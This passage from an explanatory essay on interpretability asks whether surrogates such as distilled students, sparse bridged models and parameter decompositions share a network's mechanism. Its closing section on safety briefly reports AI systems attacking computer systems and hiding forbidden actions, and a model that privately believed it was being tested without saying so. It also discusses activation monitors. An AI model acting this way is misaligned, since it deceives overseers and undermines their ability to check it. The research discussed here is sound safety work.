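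The table compares students trained on the same 100 million tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts missing words, so lower is better. GLUE is a collection of language tests, and SQuAD tests question answering.

| Student | Training | Perplexity | GLUE score | SQuAD score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers | Ordinary distillation | 15.7 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
| Six layers | With swaps | 13.6 | 76.7 | 81.3 |
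| Three layers | Ordinary distillation | 29.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 |
| Three layers | With swaps | 24.9 | 69.4 | 70.5 |

The swaps made the students better at their tasks, but Wu and colleagues did not report an IIA for either kind of student, so we do not know how much closer the students came to the teacher's mechanism. There is some reason to doubt that they came much closer, because two different alignments gave nearly the same GLUE scores, 76.7 and 76.8. One alignment matched the middle layers of the two models, and the other matched two early layers of the six-layer student with two of the teacher's last layers, so the students were trained to hold the teacher's information in different places.

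Even a perfect score on these swaps would not show that the student shares all of the network's mechanism, because swapping whole vectors does not test how the student calculated them.

Some recent work uses "causal" for a weaker kind of match. *MCD* (2026), a distillation method for models that process images and text, trains the student to respond as the teacher does when certain evidence is removed from the prompt. This is still behavioral agreement because only the input changes.

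### Sparse models with bridges to a dense one

Most networks are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are nonzero and each neuron has thousands of connections. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

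The resulting circuits can be very simple. One model closes a string with the right quotation mark using two neurons and one attention head. The first neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. The head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across 20 hand-made tasks, circuits in the sparse models were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

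A sparse model trained on its own explains only itself. To explain an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with *bridges*, which translate between the two models' activations before every attention step and every MLP. At each of these points i, an encoder fᵢ predicts the sparse model's vector sᵢ from the dense model's vector dᵢ, and a decoder gᵢ does the reverse. The decoder is linear, and the encoder is a linear map that keeps only the largest results. One part of the loss compares activations:

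Σᵢ [error(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + error(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)].

Another part of the training uses mixed runs. In some, the dense model processes a text up to point i, the encoder translates its vectors, and the sparse model finishes the computation. Others start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one. In both cases, training pushes the final probabilities towards those of the dense model.

A four-layer model has eight steps, an attention step and an MLP in each layer, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign them to the two models. Gao and colleagues would ideally have trained on all these combinations, but they used only runs that switch between the models once. Both halves of a run also process the same text, so the training doesn't cover cases where a state from one input is inserted into a run on another. As with transcoders, an attention step or MLP in the sparse model could also produce the right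 activations by a different calculation from the original model's.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether an edit to the sparse model would carry over. They chose a single number in the sparse model's activations, such as the one that records the type of quotation mark, and measured how it differed between two prompts. They multiplied this difference by the matching row of the bridge and added the result to the dense model's activations. They tried two such edits on a four-layer dense model:

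- In a string that began with a double quotation mark, they moved the quote-type value towards its value for a single one. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply.
- After "return True", Python code needs a new line, but after "while True" it needs a colon. They moved a value that marks lines beginning with words such as "while" and "if". The probability of a colon rose, though less steeply.

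These results show that the bridges connect the chosen values to directions that influence the dense model in the expected way, but not that the dense model calculates the quotation mark's type as the sparse one does, or even that it normally uses those directions, as the dispute over dormant pathways illustrates. Gao and colleagues chose the values by hand and call the work preliminary.

Another experiment supports a shared mechanism more indirectly, without using bridges. A sparse model computed how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. If it works this way, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Very long lists did cause this error, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability.

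Even with a good bridge, researchers read a small circuit rather than the whole sparse model, and that circuit may be unfaithful to the model. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple English stories. The pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate on a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. In another task, the correct output was "him" or "her", whichever matched the first of two people. Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two people had different genders. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when the genders were the same, although the model was right 81% of the time. These circuits seem to have output the pronoun that did not fit the second person.

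Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. He also set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to average values, and he concedes that using averages may give more faithful circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) offers some support for sparse training. It found that a substantial share of the remaining weights had an interpretable role on their own, a far larger share than in dense models.

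Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect to explain a leading model completely this way. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important subjects, such as deception.

### Splitting the network's own weights

Parameter decomposition does not need a second network. It splits the original network's weights into parts that add up to those weights, and optimizes the split so that only a few parts are needed for each input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition.

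The sum alone settles very little. Consider a layer that copies two numbers, whose weight matrix we can split in either of these ways:

```
1 0     1 0     0 0        1 0     0.5 0.5      0.5 -0.5
0 1  =  0 0  +  0 1        0 1  =  0.5 0.5  +  -0.5  0.5
```

Suppose that only one of the two numbers is nonzero on each input. On the input (3, 0), the first part of the left-hand split gives (3, 0), so we can remove the second part. The parts of the right-hand split give (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5), and we need both. The left-hand split is therefore better for these data. If the two numbers were always equal or opposite, the right-hand split would be better.

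The attribution-based method estimated each part's importance from gradients and kept a fixed number of parts for every input. Researchers had to guess that number, and each part took up as much memory as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced these parts with smaller pieces. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix and has *rank one*, which means that it reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output. A separate trained function gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for each input. Training then multiplies the piece by

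m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 may shrink by any amount. The loss penalizes

- differences between the sum of the pieces and the original weights,
- differences between the original outputs and those of the randomly weakened network,
- high values of g.

This method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks, including some that the earlier version could not handle.

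In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the method to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million weights. For each matrix, they added a remainder so that the pieces and remainder always sum exactly to the original weights. The remainder has an importance of zero, so training has to make it unnecessary. They also added an adversary, an optimizer that searches for the most damaging way to weaken the pieces that supposedly don't matter.

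It may seem enough to remove all the unimportant pieces at once and check the output. Bushnaq and colleagues show why it is not, with a decomposition that is really a lookup table. In a tiny version, a layer multiplies its input by 1 and the data contain three inputs. We give each input its own piece with a weight of 1 and add a remainder of −2, so that the total is 1 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 1. On the input 5:

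| What we leave on | Output |
|---|---|
| Only the piece for this input | 5 |
| All three pieces and the remainder | 5 |
| The piece for this input and one other | 10 |

The lookup table passes the first two tests and fails only when we remove some but not all of the unimportant parts. Pruning has a similar weakness. In a comment on Drori's post, a developer of parameter decomposition explains that when many nodes are removed completely, the nodes selected for removal can include important ones whose effects happen to cancel out. The suggested fix is again to remove random or deliberately damaging subsets.

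### How well the pieces hold up

Bushnaq and colleagues split the language model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of them were still in use after training, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text. The table shows the model's prediction loss on new text, where lower is better.

| Weights in use | Prediction loss |
|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 |
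| All pieces, without the remainders | 2.72 |
| Unimportant pieces weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Only pieces with an importance above zero | 2.94 |

With all its components active, the decomposition is the original network, so the two agree on every input. The explanation of a particular prediction uses only the important components, which match the original network much less closely. The original network reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

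The adversary exposes larger gaps. With 20 search steps, its choices produced a KL divergence of 0.83 between the model's probabilities and the original's, where 0 means identical predictions. With 320 steps, it was 40.2. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore change the output drastically.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect resistance to an adversary would be too strict a standard. If many inactive mechanisms each add a little noise that normally cancels out, an adversary can remove the negative contributions, keep the positive ones, and break even a correct decomposition. So when they evaluated the model, they made the adversary use the same choices for a whole batch of texts. They do not know how much resistance a faithful decomposition needs, but they suspect theirs should have more.

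Better evidence against memorization comes from an experiment in which Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half the original number to four times as many. The number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all the extra features available to them. The decomposition also predicted better than transcoders with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objective, although the decomposition was more robust to a change of objective between training and testing.

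Because the pieces are made of the network's own weights, researchers can edit them directly, without having to translate the change from the surrogate to the network. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that was important for completing an emoticon and changed the direction it writes so that the model would predict the letter "o". The edit worked but had side effects, and ordinary fine-tuning with 947 examples did better. Fine-tuning with only 10 examples disturbed predictions on nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed predictions on other text more. The researchers had picked a task that seemed to depend on very few pieces.

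Several choices remain open even when the pieces add up exactly to the network's weights. One is how finely to divide the weights. Some rank-one pieces took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the value they read was positive or negative. Training discourages this by penalizing one piece that matters half the time more than two pieces that each matter a quarter of the time, but Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the best rule. Another choice is how to group pieces from different matrices into a larger mechanism. The approach also assumes that mechanisms combine by addition in the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* calls this assumption parameter linearity and found it to be approximately true of its small networks.

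The reconstruction loss compares only final outputs, so the weakened network's intermediate activations may differ from the original's. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) ties the pieces more closely to activations. It treats each piece as a unit that reads one direction and writes another, and reconstructs the matrix's output by summing what the active pieces write.

### Outputs, activations or weights

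P and Q show what each kind of match can detect. Suppose we want to explain the ReLU network that computes P, and Q is a candidate surrogate.

| What training matches | Would it reject Q? | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs after swaps | Yes, if we swap the first pair of neurons alone. No, if we swap the whole layer, because both models then give the source's answer. | Any difference inside the states we swap |
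| Activations | Yes, if a bridge connects the first layers, because P's neurons do not determine Q's variable (a = c). | A different calculation of the same activations |
| Weights | Q cannot arise, because the pieces always add up to the P network. | A misleading division of P's weights |

Matching weights rules out the most surrogates, but the result is the hardest to understand. The 205 pieces that matter at a typical position still interact through the network's nonlinear neurons, and Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to describe those interactions. Their diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another, but don't contain enough information to calculate the model's output. Interchange intervention training can use an algorithm short enough to write down, if researchers have thought of the right one.

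## What a claim about mechanism adds to a claim about behavior

Making a surrogate share a network's mechanism takes extra computation and can make the surrogate harder to read. If the surrogate's outputs already match the network's, whether matching the mechanism is also worthwhile depends on what people will use the surrogate for.

### Two ways to multiply

The post that introduced the XOR network described a cross-layer transcoder that had replaced a two-step computation with a single step. In a 2026 discussion under the post, one reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions about new kinds of input, and suggested testing the transcoder on numbers other than 1 and −1. A co-author liked the test but thought a transcoder could pass it and still be unfaithful. For example, two systems might multiply any two numbers correctly, one by adding y copies of x and the other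 by the method children learn at school. They would give the same output for every input but work differently, and the co-author wanted a transcoder to show how the model solves the task.

The two methods behave differently if something changes inside the systems. To calculate 12 × 34, the school method looks up four products of single digits. If damage changes its stored answer for 2 × 4 from 8 to 9, it returns 409 instead of 408. Repeated addition doesn't use stored products, so it still returns 408. But if damage makes its counter stop one addition early, it returns 396, a fault that could not affect the school method. Anyone who wanted to edit one of these systems would therefore need to know which method it used. Further training can also expose a hidden difference. Lee and colleagues' two students gave nearly the same outputs, but with further training one relearned Korean much faster.

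The reader could accept all this and add the effects of edits, damage and training to the list of things worth predicting. Any remaining disagreement would be about differences that never affect a prediction. Those differences matter to someone who wants to understand the system but have little bearing on using it safely.

The multiplication example also assumes that the systems agree on every input, which testing can rarely establish. The hand-written shortcut for the XOR network matches the network exactly for all inputs between −1 and 1, but for a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the shortcut gives 0 and the network gives 1. So even someone who cares only about outputs has a reason to study the mechanism whenever the tests leave out inputs that matter.

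### Three reasons to look beyond observed behavior

Geiger and colleagues accept that their permissive notion of implementation, under which a network may implement almost any algorithm, could be enough to explain one precisely defined behavior of one system at one time. They give three reasons why people almost never want only that:

- People see a small sample of a system's behavior and want to know what it would do in other situations.
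- They want to predict what it will do after further learning, such as fine-tuning.
- Most tasks are open-ended, and nobody has specified exactly which cases they include.

Suppose a child uses algorithm P to judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. We would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, because P depends only on whether the items in each pair match. If the child fails, the internal state we took to represent sameness does so, at best, only for certain things.

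The prediction also depends on whether the child can apply the same comparison to arrows. Geiger and colleagues therefore argue that an algorithm is a good guide to new cases only if the system stores the algorithm's variables in a form that suits how the system works. To predict the effects of further learning, we also need to know how the system learns.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

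Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* that a simplified model can be misleading even when it closely matches the original on familiar inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The networks had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening brackets. To do this, the networks appeared to compute the nesting depth at each position, then use an attention head in the second layer to find the most recent unmatched bracket.

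Friedman and colleagues simplified this head's query and key vectors by keeping only their most prominent directions, calculated from 1,000 training strings. With as few as four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Someone who relied on the simplified network would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

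Another simplification caused the opposite error. When the researchers made the head attend only to its highest-scoring token, the simplified network matched the original on unfamiliar patterns but did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than those in the training data, where the original was right about 75% of the time.

The prominent directions seem to record coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and to leave out finer details that the network needs to handle unfamiliar strings. Calculating the directions from a wider range of inputs might help, but a less prominent direction can still be essential. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping two directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the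 hard one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in four-layer networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the networks on Java, simplified one attention head at a time, and compared the simplified network's predictions with the original's in cases where the original was right. Agreement was lower in programming languages the networks weren't trained on, though not in Java code with deeper nesting. The largest gap involved words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

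The networks were small, and each surrogate differed from the original in only one part. A surrogate trained from scratch on a network's outputs has less in common with that network, so there is probably less reason to expect the two to agree on unfamiliar inputs.

### Predicting when a language model will be wrong

Knowing part of a mechanism can improve predictions. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether the open language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on five tasks: supplying the missing name in a sentence, judging whether a price lies between two bounds, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction. They then altered the prompts for each task in two ways that should not change the correct answer but made the model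 less accurate. In the name task, for example, rephrasing the sentences reduced accuracy from 98% to 71%.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions to examine one new prompt at a time:

1. Start with a known algorithm for the task, and use distributed alignment search on ordinary prompts to find where the model stores one of its variables.
2. Run the model on the new prompt and record the variable's state.
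3. Copy that state into the model's runs on several ordinary prompts.
4. Score the new prompt by how reliably these runs give the output that the algorithm predicts.

If the state has its usual effect, the model has probably processed the new prompt in its usual way, and its answer is more likely to be right.

Huang and colleagues compared this method with the model's confidence in its answer and with a probe they trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The probe used the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt. The table shows results for five of the ten alterations, with the best available score for any method that had several versions. Each score is the probability that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

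| Task and alteration | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, in another currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Missing name, with names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts, with different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, with distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Instruction, rephrased | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

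Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten alterations, and its average score was about 14% higher than earlier methods' average. But on ordinary price prompts, the probe scored higher than counterfactual simulation (0.955 versus 0.907). Researchers who tested only those prompts would have chosen the probe, even though it did little better than chance when the currency changed.

Much of the improvement seems to come from testing what the internal state does. A probe that Huang and colleagues trained on the state that carries the algorithm's variable scored only 0.693 after the currency was changed. The advantage was smaller for exam questions, where the only known mechanism concerns the multiple-choice format. On ordinary exam questions, the model's confidence was slightly more informative than counterfactual simulation (0.810 versus 0.785).

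Some states in early layers passed the intervention test with a high IIA but were poor predictors of whether the model would answer unfamiliar prompts correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not it then answers correctly. They propose that when two states have a similar IIA, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts correctness.

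The results show that knowing which internal states produce a behavior can help people predict when that behavior will fail. However, the experiments do not compare a faithful surrogate with an unfaithful one. Counterfactual simulation also requires running the original model many times for each new prompt, and it predicts only whether the answer will be right, not what the answer will be.

### What each kind of match supports

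Suppose a company has a language model that should refuse to reveal customers' passwords to anyone but the account holder. The company builds a surrogate to explain when the model refuses. What the company can conclude from the surrogate depends on how it compared the surrogate with the model.

| Result of the comparison | What the company can conclude | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
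| Outputs match on a random sample of requests | How often the two are likely to disagree on similar requests | Whether a rare phrase makes the model reveal a password |
| The two are functionally equivalent | If the surrogate never reveals a password, neither does the model | Which part of the model to edit, and whether fine-tuning would weaken its refusals |
| Outputs also match after swaps of the state for "this is the account holder" | Changing this state affects refusals as the surrogate predicts, on similar requests | Whether the model can reach the same decision by another route |

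If a surrogate is functionally equivalent to a model, any claim about the surrogate's outputs also holds for the model as long as the model is unchanged, and knowing the mechanism adds nothing to those claims. But functional equivalence and passing an intervention test are separate properties, and neither guarantees the other. P and Q are functionally equivalent but fail the swaps, while a surrogate that passes every swap in a sample may still give different outputs from the model on requests outside that sample.

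To edit the model, the company needs evidence from interventions, including checks for side effects on other requests. If it plans to fine-tune the model, it would have to predict how training will change the mechanism, or repeat the tests afterwards, because even a perfectly faithful surrogate describes only the mechanism before training.

### The standard for safety work

Some of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Anthropic's team had mainly worked towards a full account of how a network's components produce its behavior, but Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that it now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

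Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only what a model writes may miss warning signs. That makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led to this behavior.

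In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers can understand most of a network's neurons and should study them directly instead of training a second model to approximate the network. This would avoid unfaithful surrogates, but researchers would still have to test their descriptions of the neurons.

One of Anthropic's newer tools shows that an explanation can be useful without a guarantee of faithfulness. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation vector and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. When Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested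 that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompts. Investigators can tolerate some false descriptions if they treat every description as a lead to check.

The evidence required therefore depends on the claim. A monitor has to detect bad behavior reliably, which its developers can measure without fully understanding how the model works. But the experiments with brackets and prices show that they need to test it on inputs unlike those they used to build it. To explain why a model took a harmful action, investigators need to change the suspected cause and see whether the action changes, but they do not need to explain the rest of the network.

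It is much harder to show that a model has no hidden way of producing a dangerous behavior, because neither a sample of outputs nor a sample of swaps can rule out a mechanism that operates only on untested inputs.
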